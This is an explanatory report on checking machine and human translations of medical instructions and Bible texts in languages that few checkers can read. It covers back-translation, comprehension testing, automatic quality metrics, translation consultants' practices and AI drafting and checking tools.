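# Checking AI translations of scripture, medical and legal texts when few people can judge them

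## Why these translations are hard to check

People now use AI systems to translate scripture, medical instructions and court judgments into languages they cannot read, so they cannot check the results themselves. In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021) used Google Translate to put "You can take over the counter ibuprofen as needed for pain" into Armenian. The translation said the patient could take an anti-tank missile for pain. That was an older system, and a patient would at least notice the mistake. But a wrong dose reads just like a right one, and a doctor who cannot read Armenian could not tell whether the instructions were safe to hand over.

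Checking a medical translation takes knowledge of the original text, the language it is translated into, and medicine. The doctor understands the English text and the medicine, but only the patient can read the Armenian translation. A bilingual neighbour can read both but may not know that Coumadin is a blood thinner. In the study by Taira and colleagues, a Chinese translation turned the drug into soybeans. The researchers combined the knowledge of different people to check the translations. Native speakers from outside health care explained aloud, in English, what each translation told them, and a doctor or nurse practitioner then rated how dangerous that meaning would be.

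Professional practice divides the work along similar lines. *MQM Terminology*, a glossary on the website of the web-standards body W3C, distinguishes a reviser, who compares the whole translation with the source, from a reviewer, who reads only the translation and checks it against the subject. A qualified checker has enough of all three kinds of knowledge to judge a translation. A city hospital can find one for Spanish, but there may be nobody for a small language. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), which presents a translation system for 1,600 languages built at Meta, describes a common pattern: the older generation speaks the local language best, along with the country's official language, while the younger generation knows English and has lost some of the local language. Translation between English and K'iche', a Mayan language, may therefore go better through Spanish,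 though this adds a step in which the meaning can change.

Marivate (2026) argues in *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* that the shortage is getting worse, because developers can extend models to new languages much faster than communities can supply people to judge the output. Fewer than 80 of Africa's 2,144 languages appear in any test set for language technology.

Most of the languages in question are low-resource, meaning they have little written or digital text from which an AI system can learn. The cutoff is a convention. Alastruey and colleagues count parallel texts, which are mostly single sentences paired with their translations. They call a language low-resource if it has fewer than one million pairs and extremely low-resource if it has fewer than 40,000, which is roughly a Bible plus one other source.

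A text is high-stakes when people act on it and a mistake can harm their health, finances or legal position. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on farm machinery manuals, reports that the organisers of a 2021 research competition defined critical errors in much the same way. Scripture needs a wider definition because a mistake can distort what a community believes its holy book teaches.

Scalable oversight is AI safety researchers' term for the general problem of supervising AI output that people cannot fully judge, or cannot judge in the volume produced. The term goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda that asked how to train a cleaning robot when nobody has time to inspect every office carefully and training has to rely on quick signals such as visible dirt. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022)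 moved the emphasis from time to ability, and to supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. Both problems arise in translation. A scholar of Pali, the language of early Buddhist scripture, could judge any page but would not have time to judge ten thousand, and the Los Angeles doctor could not read Armenian even with a year to spend on the text. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using scalable-oversight protocols in production, which is a reason to look at translation, where people already have to check work they cannot read.

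### Four basic checks

The most direct check is for a bilingual reader to compare the translation with the source, sentence by sentence. The other checks are mostly substitutes for when no such reader is available. For simple text, professional training may matter less than one would expect. Taira and colleagues' volunteers found errors in 6% of the Spanish sentences and 18% of the Chinese ones, while professional translators in an earlier study of emergency instructions found errors in 8% and 19%. The two studies used different sentences, so the similarity is only suggestive.

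In back-translation, a second person or program puts the translation back into a language the checker reads, ideally without having seen the original. The doctor can then compare the result with the English original, but a difference may come from either translation. A clumsy back-translation can make a good translation look wrong, and a back-translator who guesses the intended meaning can hide errors in a bad one. In *AskQE*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) expect the errors of a high-quality back-translation system to cause mostly false alarms. They work with languages such as Spanish and French, and the assumption looks weaker for a language the system was barely trained on.

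A checker can also ask native speakers who have not seen the source questions about the translation, such as how many tablets they may take in a day. Their answers show what the text conveys to its readers, but someone still has to translate the answers back, and any sentence that no question covers goes unchecked. Ki and colleagues automated this method with a program that writes questions about an English text, answers them once from the original and once from a machine back-translation, and compares the answers. On COVID-19 texts with planted errors, the word overlap between the answers averaged 0.815 for misspellings and 0.496 for errors that changed the meaning, where 1 means identical.

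Programs can score translations automatically. If there is a reference translation, a trusted human translation of the same text, a program can compare the new translation with it. Older measures such as BLEU and chrF count shared words or letter sequences, while newer ones such as COMET use a neural network trained on human ratings. A newly written medical leaflet has no reference, but quality estimation (QE) can predict quality from the source and the translation alone. A developer can also ask a large language model to score the translation (an LLM judge), or use embedding similarity, in which a neural network such as LaBSE turns each text into a vector, or list of numbers, and a program measures how close the two vectors are. These methods are practical to run on every sentence, but it is less clear how far to trust them. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without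 Human References?* (2026) points out that most QE research trains and tests systems on modern languages with established test data. In *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?*, Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues (2026) found that every measure they tried missed some kinds of error.

### What counts as an error

Accuracy is how closely a translation keeps the meaning of the source, with nothing added, dropped or changed. Clarity is whether the intended reader understands it, and naturalness is whether a native speaker would put it that way. (W3C's glossary puts grammar and standard usage under "fluency".) A native speaker can judge clarity and naturalness from the translation alone. Judging accuracy also requires the source, because errors in meaning may not be visible in the translation. For example, Quinjica and colleagues include a test error that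 changes a duke to a king but leaves the grammar correct.

Professional evaluators record errors with schemes such as Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). They highlight the faulty words, pick a category such as accuracy or style, and grade the severity. The annotin instructions in *Error Span Annotation* (2024) define an error as minor if the wording could be better or more natural, and major if it seriously changes the meaning or makes the text hard to read or less usable. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) converts grades into penalty points: 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major error, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error, and 25 for a segment too garbled to analyse. Many MQM schemes also have a "critical" grade, which the 2021 paper drops because its meaning depends on context and raters would have applied it subjectively.

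This weighting is sensible for comparing general-purpose translation systems, but it is awkward for a medicine label, where a reversed instruction counts as much as five clumsy phrases. In the cases below, a major error is one that changes the meaning, omits essential content or reverses a statement, unless a study has its own definition.

### One missing "not"

Suppose a leaflet reads "Do not stop taking these tablets when you feel better", and the translation loses the negation. Patients would then read an instruction to stop. The error is hard to notice because the translated sentence is short and grammatical, and sounds like common sense.

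A bilingual reader who compares the two versions will see the error if they are still alert after reading the earlier documents in the stack. A reviewer who reads only the target language will find nothing wrong with the wording, and will suspect an error only if they know how patients should take the drug.

If a translated leaflet omits "do not" from "Do not stop taking these tablets when you feel better", a literal back-translation lets the doctor see the error. But a back-translator who has worked on a hundred such leaflets knows what they usually tell patients, and may write "do not stop" without noticing that the words are missing from the translation.

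Whether a comprehension question catches an error depends on its wording. Suppose a translated leaflet wrongly tells patients to stop taking their tablets once they feel better. If the checker asks "What should you do with the tablets once you feel better?", the answer "stop" reveals the error. But "Does the leaflet tell you what to do when you feel better?" gets a yes whether the translation is right or wrong. Even with the first question, a patient who has taken the drug before might give the right answer from memory.

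A measure that counts shared words would barely lower the score for this error. In English, the reference has ten words and the faulty version has eight, all of which occur in the reference. Embeddings have the same problem, because a single negation changes so little of the sentence. *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (Kalogeros, Ntalakas and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of near-miss with 1,850 English sentences, each paired with a correct Greek translation and a copy containing one error. The best of five embedding models gave the correct version the higher score in 89.3% of cases, and a QE model called COMETKiwi did so in 94.5%, compared with 50% expected by chance. These figures, which cover 15 types of error, somewhat overstate how well the method would work for the doctor, because the test compared two versions of each translation, while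 the doctor has only one and must decide whether its score of 0.83 is low.

*Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (2026) reports that standard scores track overall adequacy and fluency but are less reliable for detecting distortions of factual content. According to *INVAR-Agri*, the best English-to-German system in the 2021 competition on critical errors reached a correlation of only 0.55 with the correct labels, where 1 is perfect, and a strong quality estimation model failed to detect removed negations in a separate adversarial test.

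Current systems seldom drop a negation when translating between large languages. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) had six open models translate short sentences among English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese, and the models kept the negation almost every time. A rule that searched for words like "not" found none in 49 of 600 English translations of negative Chinese sentences, but when the researchers read those 49, they found that 44 expressed the negation another way, such as "unclear" for "not clear". None of the four languages is low-resource, so the study doesn't show how well models preserve negation in the languages with the fewest checkers.

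### Measuring the checks themselves

At most 5 of the 49 items that the search rule flagged contained errors. As an error detector, the rule would therefore have had a precision (the share of flagged items that contain errors) of about 10% at best. Recall is the share of all errors that a check catches.

If 10 of 100 translated sentences contain major errors, and a check flags 20 sentences, including 8 of those 10, its recall is 8 out of 10, or 80%, and its precision is 8 out of 20, or 40%. Two faulty sentences reach patients, and someone reads 12 sound ones unnecessarily. Flagging all 100 would raise recall to 100%, but precision would fall to 10% and the check would save no work.

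Many checks give each sentence a score instead of a yes or no, so the sentences can be ranked from riskiest to safest. AUC ("area under the curve") measures the ranking by the chance that a random faulty translation ranks as riskier than a random sound one. With 10 faulty and 90 sound sentences, there are 900 ways to pair a faulty sentence with a sound one. If the check ranks the faulty sentence as riskier in 810 of those pairs, its AUC is 0.9. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

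The usefulness of ranking translations by risk depends on the review budget, the share of translations that people have time to read. With a budget of 10%, an expert reads the ten riskiest sentences out of 100. If ten of the 100 are faulty and six of those are among the ten the expert reads, the expert catches six of the ten errors. Ten sentences picked at random would contain one error on average. A high AUC does not guarantee such a result, because it averages over the whole ranking and the expert sees only the top.

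### How many languages, and how well

Translation quality varies even among languages that patients at a large hospital regularly speak. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) had medical translators grade the September 2024 versions of three tools on four sets of instructions. In Albanian, ChatGPT-4 averaged 3.75 out of 5 and Google Translate 3.19. The translators found potentially harmful errors by Google Translate and Microsoft Copilot in both Albanian and Portuguese, but none by any tool in Vietnamese. The sample is small, with one translator per language.

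Of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, Meta's system gives non-trivial results when translating from about 1,600 and into about 1,200. Alastruey and colleagues estimate that its translations into English convey the core meaning of most sentences for about 440 languages and are good for about 130. They extrapolated both counts from an automatic score on Bible text. Translating out of English is harder. On a test with human reference translations, a letter-overlap score with a maximum of 100 fell from 60.7 for high-resource target languages to 18.8 for extremely low-resource ones. Doctors and Bible translators often need to translate out of English, but the researchers don't say how many languages the system translates into well enough. None of their automatic metrics adequately measures grammar or naturalness in the rarer languages, and they could not determine that number without extensive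 human evaluation.

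## How consultants check Bible translations

Bible translators had to approve texts they could not read long before machine translation. Most agencies rely on a translation consultant, a specialist from outside the team who examines a draft before publication. Lutheran Bible Translators reports that Bible societies and other publishers require a qualified consultant's approval. The consultant often does not speak the language of the translation. The Forum of Bible Agencies International, an association of translation agencies, sets out a shared standard in its *Statement of Qualifications for Translation Consultants* (2024). Consultants need enough Greek or Hebrew to use scholarly resources and should be familiar with the language family, but speaking one of the team's languages is only "preferable". The consultant therefore supplies knowledge of the source text and the subject, and depends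 on other people for knowledge of the target language.

### From first draft to approval

United Bible Societies' *Quality in Bible Translation* (2023), a position paper from an international fellowship of Bible societies, lists four stages: drafting, team checking, review and testing, and consultancy. *Group Consultation* (Funnell, 2026) describes a fuller sequence at The Word for the World (TWFTW), a translation organisation where Funnell is a consultant.

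Native speakers of the target language write the draft. At United Bible Societies, they work from scholarly Greek and Hebrew editions, with word-by-word glosses where needed, and from two modern Bibles in a more widely spoken language, one fairly literal and one freer.

The translators then check each other's work. unfoldingWord, which publishes Bible translation software and manuals, recommends reading the draft aloud to a colleague who did not work on the passage. The colleague first listens for unnatural wording without looking at the source, then listens again while following the source to catch anything added, missing or changed. When the whole team meets, one member listens for naturalness, another follows the source, and a third checks whether the team has translated key terms such as "grace" consistently.

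The next step is the exegetical check. An exegete, someone trained to work out what the original text means, compares the draft with the Greek or Hebrew. Local reviewers also read the draft, and the team tests it in the community.

For community testing, unfoldingWord wants listeners who did not work on the translation and cannot answer from prior knowledge of the Bible. The tester reads a passage aloud or plays a recording, then asks prepared questions, and nobody consults the source text. If a listener answers only yes or no, the tester asks something like "How do you know that?" The tester can also note what a listener leaves out when asked to retell the passage. If several people have trouble with the same question, the team revises the passage and tests it on new listeners.

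Someone then prepares a back-translation, and the consultant goes through the text with the team. After the team revises the text, the consultant decides whether to approve it. *To Approve or Not?* (Payne, 2025) discusses consultants who feel uneasy about a translation that the team is confident in.

### How a consultant finds errors in an unfamiliar language

Before the meeting, the consultant reads the passage in the original and in several translations, looks up difficult points in commentaries, and works through a written back-translation, noting questions for the team. If there is no written back-translation, a speaker of the language back-translates aloud at the meeting, a sentence or two at a time. An oral back-translator can answer questions on the spot, but the consultant has only seconds to think about each sentence. unfoldingWord warns that hours of concentrated listening make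 checkers miss problems, and recommends a written back-translation whenever possible.

A written back-translation can be interlinear, with a gloss under every word of the draft, or free, with normal sentences in the consultant's language. The interlinear form shows how the team uses each word from verse to verse, but it is hard to read. A free back-translation is easier to read but harder to match to the draft, and it should still be fairly literal. In one from Apal, a language of Papua New Guinea, "remind you" appears as "lift up your ear", with the meaning in brackets.

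The consultant looks for meaning that the draft seems to add, omit or change. But someone who does not speak the language can only suspect an error, so unfoldingWord tells checkers to ask questions rather than announce that something is wrong. For example, a checker can ask "In what situations is this phrase used in your language?" or ask who would normally say it. The checker can also ask the team to summarise the passage, to see whether they mistake a minor point for the main one.

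A more mechanical method is to align the draft with the original. The consultant takes each Greek word, and a speaker of the target language points to the words that carry its meaning. Unmatched Greek words may mean that the translators omitted something, and unmatched words in the draft may mean that they added something. Some unmatched words will be harmless, because the translators have to spell out information that the original readers already had.

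Liriano notes in *Should Translation Consultants Keep and Share a List of Key Texts* that consultants return to the same difficult passages in project after project. At United Bible Societies, consultants who trust a team often spot-check its work, partly to leave responsibility with the translators, while other organisations check every word.

In *It's the Little Things!*, Wade (2013) counted 174 changes made when a consultant checked the Apal translation of 1 Corinthians. They ranged from a single letter to a whole verse. Only two fixed major problems of interpretation or translation, and the team rewrote both verses. Another 54 fixed minor problems of meaning in verses that were basically accurate, including 18 where the draft had left out or altered a small piece of information. The rest concerned issues such as grammar, naturalness, overloaded sentences and outdated key terms.

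Some of the 54 would have been hard to find by comparing words. In 1 Corinthians 3:15, a builder "will be saved, but only as through fire". The Apal draft closely followed the team's model text but left the impression that the man survived in a bad state. The team added two sentences to make clear that God would heal him.

Wade also describes a typing error, made while entering an earlier correction, that changed "They will not die again and again" to "They will not be again and again". Wade counts it among "other minor corrections" because the translators had understood the verse, but it changes the meaning and would be a major error by the definition used here. A back-translation made before that correction was entered would not have shown the error.

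### How a back-translation can mislead

Back-translators are most likely to hide an error when they worked on the translation themselves, because they tend to write down what they meant to say. unfoldingWord therefore asks for a native speaker who took no part in the translation and does not know the Bible well. *Draft a Back Translation*, a training module for Paratext, the most widely used Bible translation software, advises the back-translator not to look at other Bibles either. These requirements are hard to meet in a small community, where the people who speak both languages well may already be on the team.

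A fault in a translation can go unnoticed for years when readers already know the story. In Apal, the old term for crucifixion could be read to mean that Jesus himself was placed crosswise, along with the crosspiece, and nailed there. Everyone knew this was not how it happened, and according to Wade, the team left the term ambiguous for twenty years. Younger team members pointed out the problem once they were old enough for the others to listen to them.

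A careful back-translator from outside the team can also mislead the consultant. If the draft repeats a word and the back-translator varies it for style, the consultant will not see the repetition. If the back-translator replaces an idiom with its intended meaning, the consultant will not know to ask whether everyone understands it. An overly literal back-translation makes the consultant suspect problems that the draft does not have. The back-translation may also be out of date, so Paratext puts a red question mark beside any verse that the team has changed since it was back-translated.

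Some faults barely show in any back-translation. Apal verb endings mark whether two actions happen together or one after the other, and the Greek often doesn't make clear which to use. Many of the corrections that made the Apal text more natural would have made little difference to the back-translation.

United Bible Societies warns that, in the worst case, a consultant compares an English Bible with an English back-translation without looking at the original or the draft. Its own consultants sometimes use written back-translations but normally prefer interlinear glosses and conversation with the translators. But Funnell points out that consultants and translators often discuss difficult theology in English that the other side struggles to follow.

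### What consultants miss

The Apal count includes only the corrections made in one session, so it doesn't measure how much the session missed. In *Going the Extra Mile*, Vaz (2023) examined 100-verse New Testament passages from eight South Asian projects for 25 kinds of linguistic problem. The consultants who reviewed the drafts had detected only 3% to 19% of the issues Vaz found. Those figures would be the consultants' recall if Vaz's list were complete and correct, but the list is one person's judgement. It also covers language problems, where an outsider is likely to be weakest, so recall for major errors could be much higher.

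Vaz calls back-translations "notoriously unreliable" and wants consultants, even those who do not know the language, to examine the draft itself with transliteration and glossing tools.

Groff (2025), in *Who is the Dumb Consultant Who Approved This?*, describes a similar problem. Groff checked every New Testament book in two Nigerian projects and, after 18 years with each, had learned enough of the languages to follow a draft without the back-translation. Returning to books approved early on, Groff found a "massive number" of missed issues, from spelling to the interpretation of the source. This is one consultant's account and gives no counts, but Groff had no obvious reason to exaggerate the failures. Many newer projects bring in a consultant for only a book or two, so nobody stays long enough to make the same discovery.

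### Checking several languages at once

Consultants are also scarce. The Bible has just over 31,000 verses, and Funnell calculates that a consultant who checks 100 a day needs about 311 days to check them all in one language. At 100 checking days a year, that takes about three years, so a consultant could check ten Bibles in a 30-year career. These are round numbers, and spot-checking would raise the number of Bibles. Training new consultants is also slow. Wycliffe Global Alliance's *Rethinking Bible translation consultancy* describes a Cameroonian, Samuel Ngeh, who spent 12 years as an exegete and seven more working under a consultant before he was certified. Finished drafts can wait months or years for a check, and Funnell expects AI drafts and back-translations to increase the workload.

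Funnell recommends group consultation, in which one consultant, usually with trainees and exegetes, checks drafts in two to twelve related languages in the same room. TWFTW and Pioneer Bible Translators held their first session in Tanzania in 2007, checking the Gospel of Mark in six languages. The translation teams must be working on the same book with the same approach to translation, and each draft must already have gone through the earlier checks, including community testing.

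One team reads a verse aloud in its own language and gives an oral back-translation. The consultant comments on it while the other teams compare their own drafts. The consultant then checks the written back-translations of all the languages against the source, with the versions stacked line by line on a screen, and questions any team whose version looks different. Each team decides whether to change its text. An exegete follows up with one to three teams to make sure they have understood the point and made any needed changes. After a chapter or so, another team takes the lead.

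Reinier de Blois, a United Bible Societies consultant, used this method in January 2008 to check the Gospel of John in four Tanzanian languages, with 17 people in the room. He first compared the length of the four versions of a verse, because an unusually short one might have left something out. Then he compared their phrase structure and looked more closely at any version that differed from the other three. Next he identified the key terms, such as the word for "light", which made the rest of each sentence easier to work out. He asked about whatever he still did not understand. Finally, he asked the standard questions about the known pitfalls in the verse, which took little more effort for four languages than for one.

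These comparisons help a consultant find errors without knowing the languages well, but they work best when only one team has made the mistake, because if all four teams misread the verse in the same way, their versions will agree. Funnell thinks it helps when teams use the same source texts, but doing so makes shared mistakes more likely. De Blois noticed that the Tanzanian translators borrowed heavily from Swahili, and Vaz traced many potential errors in South Asia to the regional-language Bibles that teams used as models. To catch shared errors, the consultant has to rely on the standard questions and on knowing the original. A lost "not" can also be hard to spot, since it may hardly change the length of a verse.

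TWFTW's first ten Tanzanian projects started between 2004 and 2006, and all had printed New Testaments by 2016. In Orissa, India, ten teams began training in September 2014 and published New Testaments in May 2020, and six teams around Nagpur took just over five years to do the same. In Nigeria, consultants checked the work of what Funnell calls "a record 50 teams" at seven group consultations in the second half of 2021. The projects there cover only twenty languages, so that total must count many teams more than once.

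It is less clear how much of the speed comes from group checking, because translation was also getting faster for other reasons. Christianity Today's *Speedy MAST Bible Translation Hits a Bump* (2015) reports that the American Bible Society finished a New Testament in Zambia in three and a half years, a job that would have taken ten years in 1980.

Funnell estimates that group checking could let one consultant check 50 to 100 Bibles in a career. The Nigerian sessions averaged about seven teams each, which would put the total at around 70 if a group session takes no longer than a session with one team. Funnell assumes this but gives no timings. The estimate does not measure quality, and it comes from an advocate of group checking who has led much of this work.

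Funnell says the teams' work improves steadily from one consultation to the next, but gives no error counts. *Quality Assurance in an Age of Emerging Scripture Scholars* (Dasia, 2023) describes a related pilot in which one consultant mentored twelve teams for 18 months and three others joined for periodic checks. The consultants concluded that "confidence could be placed in the quality of the translations", again without figures. A fair test would have independent consultants recheck samples from group sessions and single-team sessions without knowing which was which.

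Funnell acknowledges that a consultant watching several teams may check each one less diligently, and that a team may give up a better translation because all the others have adopted the consultant's suggestion. He thinks the advantages probably outweigh these risks, partly because more people look at each verse and may catch what the consultant misses. That may be true of visible differences between the drafts, but it is less convincing for problems within a single language, since members of the other teams may not speak it well.

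### Who should approve a translation

The shortage of consultants has intensified an older dispute over who should have the final say. Local churches have long taken part in translation but, according to Christianity Today's *Local Churches Seize the Initiative of Bible Translation*, they lacked authority over the final decisions. Siebert (2019), who works for the translation organisation Wycliffe Associates, argues that the church treats the Bible as its highest authority while other bodies largely control its translation. Funnell argues that nobody would ask an English speaker who knew no German, however well educated, to give final approval to a German Bible. He wants theologically trained church leaders who are native speakers to gain a working knowledge of Greek and Hebrew and take over the consultant's role in quality assurance.

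The Forum of Bible Agencies International's *Basic Principles and Procedures for Bible Translation* (2017) allows for both consultant review and local responsibility. The Forum's members undertake to test translations as widely as possible in the community and to assess them using feedback from "a qualified consultant review or equivalent process". They also encourage existing churches to take as much responsibility as is feasible. The rules are stricter for sign language translations, which a certified consultant must check and approve. Best practice is to check the whole translation.

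The best-known test of a church-centred approach is Mobilized Assistance Supporting Translation (MAST), a method from Wycliffe Associates. Local churches choose bilingual translators, who learn the principles as they go and work on different parts of the text at the same time. An early project drafted almost half the New Testament in two weeks. Wycliffe Associates said that five checks had found no loss of quality. In the last check, according to Christianity Today (2015), an experienced consultant compared a back-translation with the Greek, so even this method used consultants at first. Wycliffe Associates' president, Bruce Smith, said that a translator could draft and check 34 verses a day, and that a whole Bible could in theory take 61 working days. At that rate, finishing in 61 days would require about 15 translators.

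In August 2015, reviewers from several other translation organisations, including TWFTW, watched a two-week MAST workshop in Ethiopia. The teams drafted the Gospel of Mark in five languages faster than usual, but according to Christianity Today the reviewers found that the drafts needed much more work before wider testing. They blamed the lack of prior training, and they expected major inconsistencies when translators worked separately on parts of the same chapter. They also cautioned against judging every MAST project by this one. Smith replied that the teams were too small and that some participants were not fluent in two languages. He still defended letting the local church choose the translators, which is how those participants were selected. The workshop is weak evidence against MAST in general, but it shows why someone needs to check the translators' qualifications as well as their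 text.

unfoldingWord separates the authority to approve a translation from the ability to check it. In its view, the church that speaks a language has the authority whatever its current skills, and training and software can improve its ability over time. Its manual asks pastors who did not work on the translation to compare it with the source in a language they understand well. Usually this means a Bible in a larger language. Such a check can find departures from that Bible but not mistakes the draft has inherited from it, so a further check aligns the draft with the Greek or Hebrew. Where nobody in the community can do this, unfoldingWord suggests working with outside checkers, who may need a back-translation.

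Pastors have an advantage over consultants because they can read every sentence of the draft. But they also know what the verses are supposed to say and may read that meaning into an unclear sentence. For this reason, unfoldingWord prefers back-translators who do not know the Bible well. Testing the draft on listeners unfamiliar with the Bible is important for the same reason, whoever gives the final approval.

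unfoldingWord publishes a translation after church leaders affirm that it is trustworthy, but says it has "no way to verify the accuracy" of the translation or of the affirmation. The ETEN Innovation Lab's *Overview of Church and Community Based (CBBT) QA Cycle* proposes a second check by regional church leaders from outside the community. A local church leader, often known as a Scripture Authentication Elder, first organises testing and review. The regional leaders then confirm that the team followed good practice and authenticate the text. An outside mentor helps if needed. The second check guards against a team approving its own work, but the regional leaders may not speak the language.

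Some communities combine the two approaches. Matawal, Wright and Gonzalez (2023), in *From Agency-centered to Church-centered Quality Assurance*, describe a Nigerian community that produced its New Testament under a consultant-led system. For the Old Testament, church leaders took charge of checking and greatly enlarged the team, but kept the consultant. The three writers report better drafts, though this is their own assessment. Paul Kimbi, who advises the Wycliffe Global Alliance on translation programmes, proposes a similar division of labour, with the consultant responsible for accuracy and the community for naturalness. The Apal verse about the builder would have been hard to assign to either, because it closely followed the model text but still gave listeners the wrong idea.

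## AI drafting and AI checking in Bible translation

Since early 2024, Scripture Forge, an online editor from the Christian language organisation SIL, has let Bible translation teams generate first drafts with AI. Teams mainly use this for the Old Testament, which makes up about three quarters of the Bible. *Context Volume Drives Performance* (Setiawan, Merx and Lau, 2026) reports that 2,574 languages had a complete New Testament in August 2025, but only 776 had a complete Old Testament.

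### How the model learns a language

SIL starts with No Language Left Behind (NLLB), a translation model from Meta that covers about 200 languages. The team's own language is usually not one of them, so SIL fine-tunes the model by training it further on a small set of new examples. According to Scripture Forge's *Translation Suggestions*, each example is a pair of sentences with the same meaning, one in a language NLLB covers and one in the new language.

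SIL's *Understanding Draft Generation* gives the example of a team that has finished the New Testament and works from the NIV, a popular English Bible. The model compares the English and local New Testaments to learn the language, then drafts Genesis from the English. The team corrects the draft, which then becomes training text for the next one. A literal back-translation often works better than the NIV as the English half of the training text, because its words match the local ones more closely.

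SIL recommends having at least the New Testament before starting. *Scripture Forge*, a description of the software, puts the minimum at about 8,000 verses in several genres, roughly the length of the New Testament. If a language has no scripture at all, local speakers can translate 8,000 selected sentences on Bible themes using an app from the company XRI Global. SIL can then train a model in two hours, according to Wycliffe Global Alliance's *That's what good tools do*. *Principles for editing an AI draft*, a course for translators in Nepal, treats the result of this shortcut as uncertain, with two question marks on the slide where the result should be described.

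Bryson (2025) reported in an overview for SIL meetings that about 300 projects were using AI drafts in October 2025. The share of teams that kept the drafting tool after trying it has risen from roughly half to about 60%.

### How good the drafts are

Setiawan and colleagues tested this kind of drafting on Dhao, an Indonesian language with fewer than 5,000 speakers. They fine-tuned a small version of NLLB on most of the 7,644 New Testament verses and had it translate the first 500 verses of Genesis, for which a human translation exists. On a letter-overlap score out of 100, the model scored 36.17 on New Testament verses held back from training and 27.11 on Genesis. A stricter score based on word fragments fell from 25.19 to 7.66. Nearly 26% of the English words in the Genesis text were new to the model, compared with 8% in the New Testament verses, and unfamiliar words sometimes made it repeat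 itself endlessly.

The researchers then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to correct the drafts, although this large language model could barely write Dhao unaided. For each verse, the model received the English, the draft, a dictionary of about 2,400 entries and around 137 example sentences. The letter-overlap score recovered to 35.21, though the stricter score reached only 19.88. The number of examples mattered more than how the researchers chose them. The improvement is large for a language with almost no text, but neither score identifies the verses that reverse the meaning. An LLM that smooths garbled text may also make the remaining errors harder to find.

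In *AI Drafting of Scriptures*, Wade (2025) compared Scripture Forge's drafts with finished translations in Apal, the Papua New Guinean language from the previous section. The model was trained on Genesis, Exodus and most of the New Testament, then drafted Ruth and Jonah. At the end of 2024, it could not produce a draft much more than 50% accurate, and Wade concluded that it was not worth using. A national translator with no formal education disagreed. He did not care where the draft came from, because working on it had affected his life.

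Other reports also conflict. Heath (2025), in *The Privilege of First Draft*, describes drafts of 1 Samuel and Psalms in Chadian Arabic with many errors in accuracy and naturalness, even though the Scripture Forge team had tried several reference translations. But Jang, a consultant who runs workshops on AI drafting, says in *The Impact of AI on Bible Translation* that participating teams with finished New Testaments call their Old Testament drafts "amazing". They may disagree partly because people check different things. Dekker (2025), in *AI in Bible Translation*, reports that teams find the drafts more natural than accurate, so a translator who focuses on how the wording sounds may be happier than one who compares it with the source.

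The Nepal course lists eight common kinds of error, most of which leave a natural-sounding sentence. The model may swap who does what to whom, so that the people rebuke the leader instead of the leader rebuking the people. It may drop the "not" from "Do not worry", or replace Naomi with the better-known Noah. The course therefore tells translators to read the passage in trusted versions and summarise its meaning aloud before they open the AI draft and look for differences. The model used for the Nepal drafts also worked from a Nepali back-translation of scripture in another language, Chhatare Limbu, so any mistake in the Limbu text or its back-translation could reappear in the new drafts.

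Careful reading takes up some of the time that the AI saves. *A Study of Equivalence in Methods of Using AI-Generated Drafts* (Duncan, 2025) compares three ways of working in a field study: drafting by hand, editing the AI draft directly, and drafting by hand with the AI version open as a reference. The researchers measured time, quality, and how well the translators understood the passage afterwards. According to Bryson, translators who used the AI draft as a reference worked faster than those without one, understood the passage at least as well, and produced drafts that consultants rated higher. That is encouraging, but Bryson gives no figures and doesn't mention how direct editing performed.

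### What the checking tools compute

Consultants and teams can also use software to look for errors, whether a person or a model wrote the draft. Several tools use word alignment, in which a program compares the draft with an established Bible verse by verse and counts which words tend to occur together. If a word in the draft appears in nearly every verse that has "water" in English, and rarely elsewhere, the program links the two.

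Greek Room, a set of checking tools from the University of Southern California, colours each link between aligned words by its strength. The colours help a checker find unusual translations, missing words and words that do not belong, according to Greek Room's *Word Alignment Visualization*. The method resembles a consultant's word-by-word comparison with the Greek, but does not require a speaker of the target language to be present. It should be able to catch a missing "not" if the language has a separate word for it, but the error may be much harder to see if the language marks negation with a verb ending. Alignment can also show whether key terms are translated consistently. If the draft uses one word for "grace" in forty verses and another in three, the checker can look at those three.

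An ordinary spell checker needs a word list, which many of these languages lack. Greek Room's *Spell Checking* describes a substitute that looks for words that sound nearly alike and align with the same word in another language. It found likely inconsistencies, including two spellings of the Hindi word for "shepherds", in a Bible that had already been through several years of checking. Another tool, Wildebeest, checks for problems with individual characters, such as a letter from the wrong script that looks right on the screen. USC Viterbi's *To the Ends of the Earth* (2023) presents the tools as a way to flag objective problems like these. People still have to judge the meaning of a verse, since a mistranslated verse can pass the spelling and character checks.

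SIL's Augmented Quality Assessment (AQuA) is also designed to measure meaning. Its entry in the Tools.Bible directory lists word alignment and similarity in meaning as measures of accuracy. AQuA tests clarity by checking whether a program can answer questions from the draft, and naturalness by calculating the reading level and its consistency. Heat maps show the consultant which verses to examine first. Similarity scores and automatic question answering depend on a model that can interpret the target language. The directory lists AQuA for medium-resource languages, so the languages with the fewest checkers may benefit least.

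The best-known success for AQuA concerns a translation from Asia that had passed every human check and was ready to publish. According to Tools.Bible's *Translation Team Discovers Incomplete Verse Just Before Publishing*, the team ran AQuA and found that part of a verse was missing, along with words they thought were wrong or inconsistent. A consultant or trainee consultant confirmed the problems and said that nobody would have found them before publication without the tool. This developer's anecdote quotes three SIL staff members but doesn't report how many sound verses AQuA flagged or how many errors it missed, so it can't establish the tool's precision or recall. It is still believable, because missing text is the kind of error that alignment detects well and tired readers overlook.

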